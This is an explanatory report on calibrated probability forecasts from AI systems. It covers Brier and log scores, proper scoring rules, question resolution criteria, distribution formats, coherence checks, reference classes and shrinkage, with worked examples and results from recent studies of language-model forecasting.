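# Getting calibrated probabilities from AI systems, and keeping them calibrated

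## What it means for a probability to be calibrated

A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that a forecaster assigns to a statement that will later prove true or false. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, or a 15% chance that a parliament passes a bill by June. Weather forecasters worked out much of the theory of probability forecasts. People now also ask for these forecasts from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

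A forecaster is calibrated over a set of days if it rained on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, on about 10% of the days given a 10% chance, and so on for every probability the forecaster used. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single dry day doesn't show that a 70% forecast was wrong. If it rained on only half of the 70% days, the forecaster was overconfident, meaning that the probabilities were too extreme. An underconfident forecaster gives probabilities that are too close to 50%. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an early example of overconfidence in a table of 85 rain forecasts, where rain followed only about half of the forecasts that put its chance at 80% or more.

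### The chance of an event and the chance of being right

People use "confidence" for two different probabilities they want from AI systems. One is the probability of an event, such as Brazil winning on Saturday. The other is the probability that the system's own answer to a question is right, such as its answer to "Which is the longest river in France?" The river question already has a fixed answer, so all of the doubt concerns what the system knows, whereas the match would be uncertain even to someone who knew everything there was to know on Friday.

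For a yes-or-no forecast, the probability of the event and the confidence in the answer convert into each other. A system that puts rain at 10%, and so answers "no rain", should be 90% sure of that answer. But the two call for different reactions. A 50% forecast for a fair coin can't be improved, whereas a 50% chance of having named the right river is a reason to look it up. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty that more training data or better retrieval could reduce from uncertainty that neither can remove.

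*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, studies a model's own answers. It distinguishes the probability that a particular proposed answer is true from the probability, before any answer is proposed, that the model will answer a question correctly.

Models can also be asked for a confidence score that is not the probability of any particular event. In one prompt, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) asks for an event's probability and then, on a separate scale from 0 to 1, for the model's confidence in that probability. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected a similar score from seven models on all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup, and explicitly does not treat it as the chance of being correct. Such a score can still help sort good forecasts from bad ones without being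 calibrated. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, a model's favoured outcome came true 49.8% of the time when its confidence was low for that model, and 73.1% of the time when it was high.

### Three forecasters and a hundred days

Take 100 days, 40 of them rainy. Forecaster A gives a 40% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B gives 70% on 50 of the days, of which 35 turn out rainy, and 10% on the other 50, of which 5 do. Both are perfectly calibrated. Yet A's forecasts are useless for telling one day from another, and B's are not. The missing quality is discrimination: how far a forecaster gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. (Statisticians call it "resolution", a word that forecasters also use for the settling of a question.)

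Forecaster C sorts the days exactly as B does, except that C gives 99% where B gives 70%. C discriminates as well as B but is badly overconfident.

The usual way to put all this into one number is the Brier score. Code each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the difference between forecast and outcome, square it, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

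Here p is the forecast, y the outcome and N the number of forecasts. A lower score is better. A is off by 0.6 on 40 rainy days and by 0.4 on 60 dry ones, so A's score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.15 for B and 0.192 for C. C is miscalibrated but scores better than A, who is perfectly calibrated, so a Brier score alone can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated.

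In 1973 Murphy, a meteorologist, showed how to take the score apart:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the three parts with hardly any algebra. Base uncertainty is the score of someone who gives the overall frequency every time, as A does. With 40% rainy days, that score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Calibration error is how much C's score improves when each forecast is replaced with the frequency that actually followed it. The 99% becomes 70% and the 10% stays, so the corrected forecasts match B's. The score improves from 0.192 to 0.15, a calibration error of 0.042. Discrimination is the difference between base uncertainty and the score of the corrected forecasts, 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09.

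The calibration error is the squared gap between each forecast value and the observed frequency for that value, averaged over the forecasts. For C that is half of (0.99 − 0.70)², since the 10% days contribute nothing. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those observed frequencies and the overall frequency. This gap is (0.7 − 0.4)² for half the days and (0.1 − 0.4)² for the other half, so the average is again 0.09.

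| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| B: 70% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| C: 99% or 10% | 0.042 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.192 | 0.86 |

The distinction between calibration and discrimination matters in practice because poor calibration is easier to fix. Zhu and Ebert's teaching material on weather forecasts points out that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but cannot add discrimination. Relabelling turns C into B, but no relabelling of A's 40% will separate the wet days from the dry ones.

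Base uncertainty depends only on the questions, so Brier scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly. If an event happens 5% of the time, a constant forecast of 5% scores 0.0475, which looks excellent but takes no skill. Scores can also be on different scales. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figure for yes-or-no questions. Schröder and colleagues use that version for win, draw and loss, where giving a third to each outcome scores 0.67. Their best model's 0.506 is better than that baseline, though the same score would be very poor in the example of the hundred days of rain.

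Calibration is useful even when forecasts are as uninformative as A's, because it lets people predict the total consequences of acting on them. Höltgen (2026) illustrates this with an umbrella example in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet without one causes 3. Carrying it is then the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. Someone who follows A carries it every day, expects 60 units of annoyance in total, and gets 60. Someone who follows B expects 30 and gets 30, while someone who follows C expects 15.5 but also gets 30. The better discrimination of B and C reduced the total annoyance, but only the calibrated forecasts, A and B, predicted it correctly. C's follower still made the right choice every day, because 99% and 70% are both above the threshold. With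 a threshold of 80%, they would fall on opposite sides, and C's follower would have made wrong choices too.

### Why the score rewards an honest number

Brier's worry in 1950 was that forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather, and shade their forecasts to suit it. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q and reports r. By the forecaster's own lights, the score to expect is

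q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²
= (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise. Since the second term does not depend on r, reporting any number other than the honest one, q, makes the expected score worse.

A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if no report does better in expectation than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. It is easy to invent a rule that isn't proper. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the example of the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

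Propriety makes honesty the best policy. It doesn't make the honest forecaster calibrated, because C may sincerely believe in that 99%.

The other widely used proper rule is the log score, or log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The penalty for a 70% forecast of rain is 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it does not. The difference from the Brier score is clearest for forecasts near 0% or 100%. When the event fails to happen, a 99% forecast gets a penalty of 0.98 on the Brier scale, where the maximum is 1, and 4.6 on the log scale, which has no maximum. A 100% forecast that fails gets an infinite log penalty. C beat A on the Brier score but loses to A on the log score because C forecast a 99% chance of rain on 15 days that stayed dry. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast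 evaluation*, accept such reversals as unavoidable. All proper rules rank the true probabilities first in the long run, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently, so whoever picks the rule also decides which mistakes count most.

This report often uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of an event. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 70% has 0.85, 90% has 2.2, and 99% has 4.6. Probabilities below 50% mirror these with a minus sign. The step from 99% to 99.9% is larger on this scale than the step from 50% to 90%, and it should also take more evidence. Many methods for correcting overconfidence only shrink the log-odds toward 0.

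### Calibrated on which questions?

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated over the whole year, but not over the 50 days on which B gave 70%. A gave 40% on those days, and it rained on 70% of them. B's calibration can also fail on a subset of days. For example, if 25 of B's 70% days were in winter and 25 in summer, it might have rained on 22 of the winter days and 13 of the summer days. B's 70% would then be right for the year but too low for winter (88%) and too high for summer (52%), so a user who consulted B only in summer would find it overconfident.

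So calibration is a property of a forecaster on a set of questions. We can't say whether the single forecast of 70% for next Tuesday is calibrated. Höltgen defines forecasts as calibrated for a given finite set of events if they add up to the number of events that happen. Matching the total is a weak test, since someone who gave 10% on B's wet days and 70% on B's dry ones would also predict 40 rainy days out of 100. In the everyday sense, forecasts are therefore calibrated only if each group of equal forecasts passes the test separately. A reliability diagram plots the result for each group, and the expected calibration error (ECE) averages the errors across groups.

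Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it would answer trivia questions correctly, then tested it on arithmetic, programming and story completion. Its predicted probabilities still helped separate the questions it could answer from those it could not, but they were poorly calibrated on the new tasks.

Höltgen proves a result that gives limited grounds for trusting a good record. If the questions in the record are a random draw from a larger population, the average error in a large record will usually be close to the average error in the population. For example, if the true average error is 0.2, fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 questions would show an error below 0.05. This result depends on the draw being random. Next year's questions are not a random draw from a population that includes last year's, and the mathematics can't be used to predict how different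 they will be.

### How a language model comes by a probability

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

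These numbers come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. They minimise the log score, which gives some reason to expect calibrated token probabilities, at least on text resembling the training text. Kadavath and colleagues found that large pretrained models were also well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the questions showed lettered options.

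Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it on example answers to instructions and through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that this stage hurts calibration even where it improves accuracy. Their main evidence is OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which is several model generations old. They found no calibration results in the published reports on nine newer models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

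A token probability is how likely a model is to write a particular token. When a model writes "70%", it may have given the token "70" a probability of 0.3, and neither number has to match how often the event happens. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such written, or verbalized, probabilities are just more generated text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports this with evidence that models gave some wrong answers a confidence near zero when the user had supplied them, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as the model's own. Written probabilities aren't necessarily worthless, though. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that, for models that have been through post-training, they are sometimes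 better calibrated than the token probabilities. The only way to tell whether either kind of probability is calibrated is to compare it with outcomes.

Checking forecasts against outcomes also requires knowing a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. A question that was settled before the cutoff may test memory instead of foresight. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models, without web search, on 3,000 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket. On questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, against about 0.216 for always forecasting the overall frequency, as forecaster A does. The paper calls these questions "post-cutoff", but its own table lists later cutoffs than that date for three of the four models, one as late as January 2026, so memory could have helped. Memory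 probably does not explain the whole margin, because the model with the best score, Claude Opus 4.1, has a cutoff of March 2025, before any of those questions were settled.

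## Stating the question and its possible outcomes

Checking calibration means comparing forecasts with outcomes, so people have to be able to agree afterwards on what the outcome was. With a question like "Will measles be bad next year?", they may not agree, because one reader may call 80 cases bad while another would call the year bad only if someone died. Without an agreed outcome, a model's forecast of "60%" can't be scored.

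A scoreable question states an event, a deadline, a source that will settle it, and what to do in awkward cases. The measles question could become:

> Will the national health agency report more than 100 laboratory-confirmed measles cases for 2027? The answer depends only on the first annual total the agency publishes, even if it is later revised. Cases caught abroad count if the agency includes them in that total. If the agency publishes no total by 1 July 2028, the question is void.

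Forecasters call these rules the resolution criteria. They matter a great deal for bots, which are programs that send forecasting questions to language models and submit the answers. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for bots, gives its own bots a prompt with separate slots for the resolution criteria and the fine print, and a statement that nothing has met the criteria yet. After the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus published advice from 37 bot makers, one of whom had lost 90 points by leaving that statement out. For comparison, the tournament's winner averaged about 19 points a question. Another bot maker's worst miss, almost twice the size of the next, came from a bot that didn't treat questions about events "before" a date as covering only future events.

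In a calibration record, misread questions look like overconfidence. Suppose a bot's 95% forecasts come true 95% of the time when it has understood the question, but only half the time when it hasn't. If it misreads one question in ten, its 95% forecasts come true 90.5% of the time. Shrinking all its probabilities would fix the average, but the bot would still misread just as many questions.

### Four forms of answer

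The same uncertainty about measles can go into several kinds of answer. The ones below all fit together:

| Form | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | More than 100 cases? | 40% |
| Several options | 0–50, 51–100, 101–200, or more than 200? | 20%, 40%, 35%, 5% |
| Ladder of thresholds | More than 50? 100? 120? 200? | 80%, 40%, 30%, 5% |
| Percentiles | Which counts have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of not being exceeded? | 40, 80, 160 |

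Yes/no questions are the easiest to score, and Metaculus converted numeric questions to yes/no questions in its 2024 bot tournament. But a question about whether there will be more than 100 cases treats 101 and 1,000 as the same outcome. A badly placed threshold also makes the question nearly useless, because everyone already knows the answer.

A ladder of thresholds keeps more of the information, but its questions aren't independent tests. If 300 people catch measles, all four resolve "yes" together. With percentiles, the forecaster is given the probabilities and supplies the counts, the reverse of a ladder. This suits an asker who doesn't know which thresholds would be informative. The asker can check calibration by counting how often the outcome lands at or below each percentile. For the 10th percentile, this should happen on about one question in ten.

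### From percentiles to a full distribution

Three percentiles don't give a probability for every count. The simplest way to fill the gaps is to draw straight lines between them. The measles forecast gives a 50% chance of 80 cases or fewer and a 90% chance of 160 or fewer. A count of 100 is a quarter of the way from 80 to 160, so the chance of 100 cases or fewer is 50% plus a quarter of the 40-point difference, which is 60%. The chance of more than 100 cases is therefore 40%.

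Another option is a lognormal curve, which is symmetric in ratios instead of differences. It also passes exactly through the three points, since each is double the one before, but it gives a 34% chance of more than 100 cases. The difference of six percentage points comes entirely from the choice of curve.

The tails are more dangerous because the forecast leaves 10% for counts above 160 without saying how to spread it. A curve that stops at 240 gives 250 cases zero probability, so that outcome would bring an infinite log penalty. The lognormal curve gives about 2% to counts above 250. The range displayed on a website creates a similar problem, which Metaculus addressed by letting forecasters put probability outside the range. On a question about supersonic transport with a range ending in 2030, all later dates scored the same and could stand for "never".

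To score a whole distribution, researchers often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, y is the actual outcome, and the bracket equals 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores of these forecasts over every possible value of x, so a lower score is better.

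*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) used CRPS to test whether language models could state distributions directly. The models chose a type of curve and its parameters for each of 178 statistics that were unlikely to appear in their training data, such as the average weight of US adults with a particular combination of medical conditions. The baseline was an estimate from just five randomly drawn data points. The CRPS of OpenAI's o4-mini was 2.4 times the baseline's on salaries, 1.2 times on health and about the same on company finance. CRPS also penalises a distribution centred in the wrong place, so these ratios don't measure calibration alone. Newer models may do better.

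Bot makers disagree about what to ask for. Metaculus (2026), in a synthesis of its tournaments, reports that one successful bot maker did better after switching from percentiles to a mean and standard deviation, but calls the evidence only "suggestive". A mean and standard deviation fully determine a normal curve, so there are no gaps between percentiles to fill, but a normal curve may be the wrong shape. The lognormal measles forecast has a mean of about 93 and a standard deviation of about 54, and a normal curve with those figures gives a 4% chance of fewer than zero cases.

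Bots can forecast well using percentiles. According to its maker, the winner of the spring 2026 tournament builds its numeric forecasts from percentiles and spikes. The best-placed open-source bot, nostreambot, smooths its distributions with PCHIP, which draws a curve through the given points without letting it dip between them. A bot maker who widened the normal curve's standard deviation told Metaculus that this hurt calibration in the tails. None of these reports comes from a controlled comparison, so the choice needs testing on each bot's own resolved questions.

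### How the division of outcomes changes the answer

Options should be mutually exclusive (no two can both happen) and exhaustive (one of them must happen). Metaculus gives "Who will be Japan's next Prime Minister?" as an example of a multiple-choice question and requires the probabilities to add up to 100%. A list of only five names would therefore give everyone else a zero chance, unless it also included an option for "someone else".

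Splitting an outcome on the list into parts also tends to raise the total probability people give it, a finding that *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes as long-documented. A traveller might put the chance of a delayed flight at 20%, then give figures that add up to 35% when asked separately about weather, crew, technical faults and everything else. One explanation is that the traveller hadn't thought of some causes until asked about them.

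*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two versions of this pattern on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. The test used 160 items, each with three possible labels, such as whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. When asked about each label separately, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. Qwen's showed no such excess. Neither model gave more probability to "either Y or Z" than to "not X", which a model following the human pattern would do.

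This is weaker evidence against the human pattern than it seems. Every question repeated the definitions of all three labels, so listing the parts couldn't add a possibility that the question hadn't already mentioned. A forecasting question such as "Will the flight be late?" includes no such definitions. It is safer to ask about all the options together and to divide the outcomes the same way in all the forecasts being compared.

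### Asking for every candidate answer

The same idea can help with a model's confidence in its own answers. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) compared asking a model for one answer and a confidence, for two guesses with a probability each, and for all plausible answers with probabilities adding up to 1. The third request included "None of the above" when the question came without options. The answer with the highest probability then counted as the model's answer.

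The results for GPT-4.1 show where this helped. The last three columns give the expected calibration error:

| Test | Accuracy | One answer | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam) | 94% | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.073 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 81% | 0.172 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| MedXpertQA (harder medical exam) | 42% | 0.564 | 0.402 | 0.290 |
| HotpotQA (open questions) | 68% | 0.290 | 0.206 | 0.170 |
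| MedCaseReasoning (diagnosis) | 67% | 0.263 | 0.165 | 0.030 |

The accuracy column is for the one-answer request, and accuracy changed little with the other requests. Asking for the full distribution improved calibration on four tests and worsened it on MedQA, where GPT-4.1 was nearly always right and had little overconfidence to remove. DeepSeek-V3's calibration also worsened on MedQA, from 0.029 to 0.096. Part of the gain on harder tests may therefore come simply from lower confidence, but not all of it can, because GPT-4.1 also got better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

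Including "none of the above" as an outcome reduced calibration error, especially for a small model. Without it, Qwen3-4B's calibration error on the open questions and diagnoses rose from 0.331 to 0.501, because the model had to divide all its probability among the answers it had generated. GPT-4.1's error rose only from 0.100 to 0.126.

The method failed on olympiad problems. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 73% to 67% and its calibration error rose from 0.239 to 0.305. Wang and colleagues suggest that a mathematical derivation leads to a single answer and leaves few plausible alternatives to list. Training the model with a reward for calibrated confidence recovered the loss. All of these questions had fixed answers, so the gains may not carry over to forecasts of events. (How the wording of a request affects the probability is a matter for a later section.)

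### Coherence checks

Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of more than 100 measles cases and, in a separate conversation, a 45% chance of more than 120. They can't both be right, because every count above 120 is also above 100. Together they imply a −5% chance of a count from 101 to 120. Probabilities that avoid such contradictions are coherent. Coherence also requires that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%, and that percentiles come in ascending order.

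Repairing a contradiction can improve the score whatever happens. Here are the two Brier penalties added together, before and after replacing both forecasts with 42.5%:

| Outcome | 40% and 45% | 42.5% and 42.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases or fewer | 0.3625 | 0.3613 |
| 101 to 120 cases | 0.5625 | 0.5113 |
| More than 120 cases | 0.6625 | 0.6613 |

Language models still fail these checks. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li and colleagues asked models how likely it was that a label was X and, separately, that it was not X. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Jev's total was off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's was off by 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from its token probabilities. With the second method, Qwen leaned towards "no" on both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

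Some of this is noise. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that older models such as GPT-4 gave different answers when asked the same question again, especially in the middle of the scale. But Jev's contradictions were about five times as large as its variation between repeats could explain.

A developer can run these checks before any question resolves, because they don't require outcomes. But passing them doesn't show that a system is calibrated. When Forecaster C in the previous section gave a 99% chance of rain, it rained 70% of the time. If C also gives a 1% chance of a dry day, the two forecasts are coherent but just as overconfident.

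Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. Suppose A always answers "Will it rain?" with 40%, B answers "Will it stay dry?" with 30% on half of the days and 90% on the other half, and both are perfectly calibrated. Their probabilities should add up to 100% each day, but they add up to 70% on half of the days and 130% on the other half.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks for the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens. For example: if parliament makes measles vaccination compulsory for schoolchildren before 1 March 2027, will the agency report more than 100 cases for that year? The definition is

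P(event given condition) = P(event and condition) / P(condition)

so a 20% chance of the law and a 6% chance of both the law and more than 100 cases give a conditional probability of 30%. The overall forecast of 40% then implies a 42.5% chance of more than 100 cases without the law, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 42.5% = 40%. This makes another coherence check.

If the condition fails, the usual rule is to void the question and score nobody. Forecasters still do best by reporting their honest probability. If the condition holds with probability c, and a forecaster whose honest conditional probability is q reports r, the expected Brier penalty is c × [(r − q)² + q(1 − q)], which is lowest when r equals q.

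The drawback is that conditional questions produce fewer scores. If each condition has a 10% chance, 100 questions produce about ten scores, which don't measure how good the other 90 forecasts were. An asker can avoid this by posing two ordinary questions, one about the condition and one about the condition and the event together, and dividing the second probability by the first. Both questions always resolve, but small errors in the probability of a rare condition cause large errors in the ratio.

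A conditional probability also doesn't measure the effect of the condition. Parliament might pass the vaccination law because an outbreak has already started. The forecast with the law could then be higher than the forecast without it, even if the law prevents cases. Metaculus left conditional questions out of its spring 2026 bot tournament. A later section covers how well models answer them.

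## Choosing comparison cases and starting from a base rate

Once the question is settled, a forecaster can get a first probability from the record of similar events. Suppose a rail union is about to hold a strike ballot, and the question is whether a strike will begin within three months. If 40 of the last 200 such ballots at transport companies were followed by a strike within three months, a sensible first forecast is 20%. The 200 ballots are a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, and 20% is its base rate.

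Someone who gave 20% for every transport ballot would be calibrated for as long as the rate held, but would discriminate no better than forecaster A, who gave a 40% chance of rain every day. Getting further takes four steps:

1. List the classes the event could belong to, before looking at their outcomes.
2. Count the cases in each class and how many of them ended in the event.
3. Choose one class or blend several.
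4. Adjust the result for whatever is particular to this case.

The counting needs care. Newspapers report strikes more reliably than ballots that ended in a quiet deal, so a count taken from headlines will be too high. The class should include every ballot that would have looked similar beforehand. The time span also has to match. If the only available figure is a 20% chance of a strike over a whole year, and the risk is steady, the chance over three months is about 5.4%. (Four quarters in a row with a 94.6% chance of no strike give an 80% chance of none all year.)

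### One event, many classes

The same ballot is a transport ballot, a rail ballot, a ballot by this union and a ballot held during high inflation. Strikes may have followed these kinds of ballot at quite different rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty, known as the reference class problem, in 1949.

The reference class problem is most serious for theories on which each event has one true probability, because anyone who holds such a theory has to say which class supplies it. The philosopher Alan Hájek responded in 2007 by making the class part of the probability. We can then state the probability that John Smith will live to 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, without claiming that he has a single probability of doing so.

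Höltgen, who discusses both philosophers, objects that naming the class still doesn't determine the probability, since two mortality tables can give different rates for the same group. Höltgen thinks the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because every probability comes from a prediction method, which is a choice of facts and a rule for turning them into a number. For example, Angelina Jolie's doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably from data on women with a particular gene mutation. Doctors who grouped patients differently could have given another figure, and neither would have been her one true risk. Different methods can be calibrated on different sets of cases, so Höltgen advises choosing one that can be expected to be calibrated on the sets you care about.

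This ends the search for a true class, but it leaves the practical work to the forecaster, who has to decide which cases matter. A ministry that only wants to predict the total number of transport strikes can use 20% for every ballot. A commuter on this line needs forecasts that hold up for this union, and 20% could be far too low. The forecaster also has to judge whether the promise of calibration is credible, which is hard when the class that matters contains only a handful of cases. (A later section covers multicalibration, which asks for approximate calibration on many overlapping groups at once.)

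### Narrow classes and broad ones

Say this union has held four earlier ballots at this company, and three of them led to strikes. These are the closest comparisons available, but a rate of 75% from four cases could easily be too high. If the true rate were 20%, at least three of four ballots would lead to strikes about 3% of the time. The broad class's 20% rate comes from plenty of cases, but many of them have little in common with this one.

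A forecaster can blend the two by treating the broad class as if it added some extra cases to the narrow one. If the broad class counts as 10 cases, it adds 10 ballots and, at 20%, two strikes:

(3 + 2) / (4 + 10) = 5/14 ≈ 36%

In general, with k events in n close cases, a broad rate of m and a weight of w cases,

estimate = (k + w × m) / (n + w)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the narrow rate toward the broad one. The pull weakens as close cases accumulate.

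The weight doesn't depend on the size of the broad class. Two hundred ballots pin down the average rate fairly well, but they don't show whether this union is typical. What matters is how much the long-run rates of different unions vary. If they all lie near 20%, this union's probably does too, and three strikes in four ballots were mostly bad luck. If they vary widely, the union's own record deserves more trust. When the rates follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, the weight is

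w = m(1 − m)/v − 1

where v is the variance of the unions' true rates. The table gives the spread as a standard deviation, the square root of v:

| Spread between unions | Weight of broad class | Estimate from 3 strikes in 4 | Estimate from 30 strikes in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 points | 2 cases | 57% | 72% |
| 12 points | 10 cases | 36% | 64% |
| 6 points | 50 cases | 24% | 44% |

The records of other unions show how large the spread is. Suppose 20 unions have held ten ballots each, and their strike rates have a standard deviation of 17 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of almost 13 points even if every union had the same true rate. Removing the part due to luck leaves a true spread of about 12 points, which gives a weight of about 10. This is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 unions, so it helps to check which weight would have given the best scores on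 past ballots, using only the cases known at the time of each one.

Shrinkage also prevents a tiny class from producing a forecast of 0% or 100%. If none of the four ballots had led to a strike, the estimate would be 2/14, or 14%. A forecast of 0%, based on only four cases, would incur an infinite log penalty if a strike then occurred.

### Adjusting for the particular case

The 36% doesn't account for anything specific to this ballot. Suppose the company has just withdrawn its pay offer, and that companies did this before half of past strikes but before only a quarter of ballots that didn't lead to one. A withdrawal is then twice as likely if a strike is coming as if one isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, this doubles the odds of a strike from 5:9 to 10:9, which is a probability of 53%.

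The usual mistake is to count evidence twice. A union leader's angry speech and a newspaper report of that speech are one piece of evidence. If the reference class contains only ballots held after an offer was withdrawn, the base rate already includes the effect of the withdrawal.

Language models don't seem to be good at doing this calculation explicitly. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested it while developing the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, a system that searches the web and revises a probability as it reads. (This is not the Murphy who decomposed the Brier score.) For each batch of search results, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical they would be if it were not. The ratio of the two ratings determined how the odds changed.

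On 80 questions, the best version of this explicit method had a Brier score of about 0.117. A model that read the same evidence and just wrote a new probability scored a better 0.088. The explicit method did best when Murphy cut each step to 35% of its size in log-odds, as one would expect if successive search results repeated each other. Murphy chose the 35% using the same 80 questions, which gave the explicit method an advantage, but it still scored worse.

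### Do base rates help AI systems?

Counted base rates can forecast fairly well on their own. Murphy computed them for questions that ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, generates from data series. They included 0% for a tenfold jump in a measure of armed conflict, 23% for any increase in one, and 58% for a rise in a share price. Always answering the base rate gave a Brier score of about 0.174, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% and 0.139 for the full system. Foresight-32B, a language model trained for forecasting, did slightly worse than the base rates on the questions it answered, though the gap could be due to chance.

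The baseline may make base rates look slightly more accurate than they are. Murphy writes that they were computed only from earlier data, but the heading of their table refers to all the benchmark's questions, which would include some of the answers. Giving the full system the base rates barely changed its score. Murphy's explanation is that the system finds better data by searching, and a base rate adds little for a forecaster that can look up the recent history of the series.

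Telling a model to think about base rates is a different matter from supplying counted ones. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. They used four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024. The results for the prompts closest to this section's method were:

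| Instruction added to the request | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Estimate several reference classes and weight them by how informative they are | −0.004 |
| Start from a prior and update it with Bayes' rule for each piece of information | +0.030 |

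A negative change is an improvement. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so the first two gains are small. Neither was statistically significant in the main analysis, which corrected for the number of prompts tested, though each would have been without that correction. Both were significant in a simpler analysis, even after correction. But that analysis treated all the forecasts as independent, although the four models had answered the same 100 questions, so it probably overstated the evidence.

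In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the prompts and added OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Combining the first two instructions changed the score by only −0.004, and no combination reliably improved it.

The "Bayesian" prompt clearly worsened forecasts in both analyses of the first study. Its forecasts were on average 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. This would be consistent with overconfidence, but the study measured Brier scores, not calibration. A prompt to reason step by step also produced more extreme forecasts (17 points from 50%) without worsening the score, so extremity alone can't explain the result. Metaculus reports that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles also did significantly worse in two of its own small tests.

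These experiments provide little evidence about the value of a real count. The prompts contained no historical data, so the models had to supply any "historical frequency" from memory. The models are also several generations old.

Tournament evidence is more recent but weaker in other ways. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* collected answers from 39 developers, including 29 prize winners, after the autumn 2025 bot tournament. Among the prize winners, calculating base rates explicitly and rigorously correlated with score at 0.38 (p = 0.032). About six of the top 15 winners (40%) reported doing so, compared with about one in the bottom half (7%).

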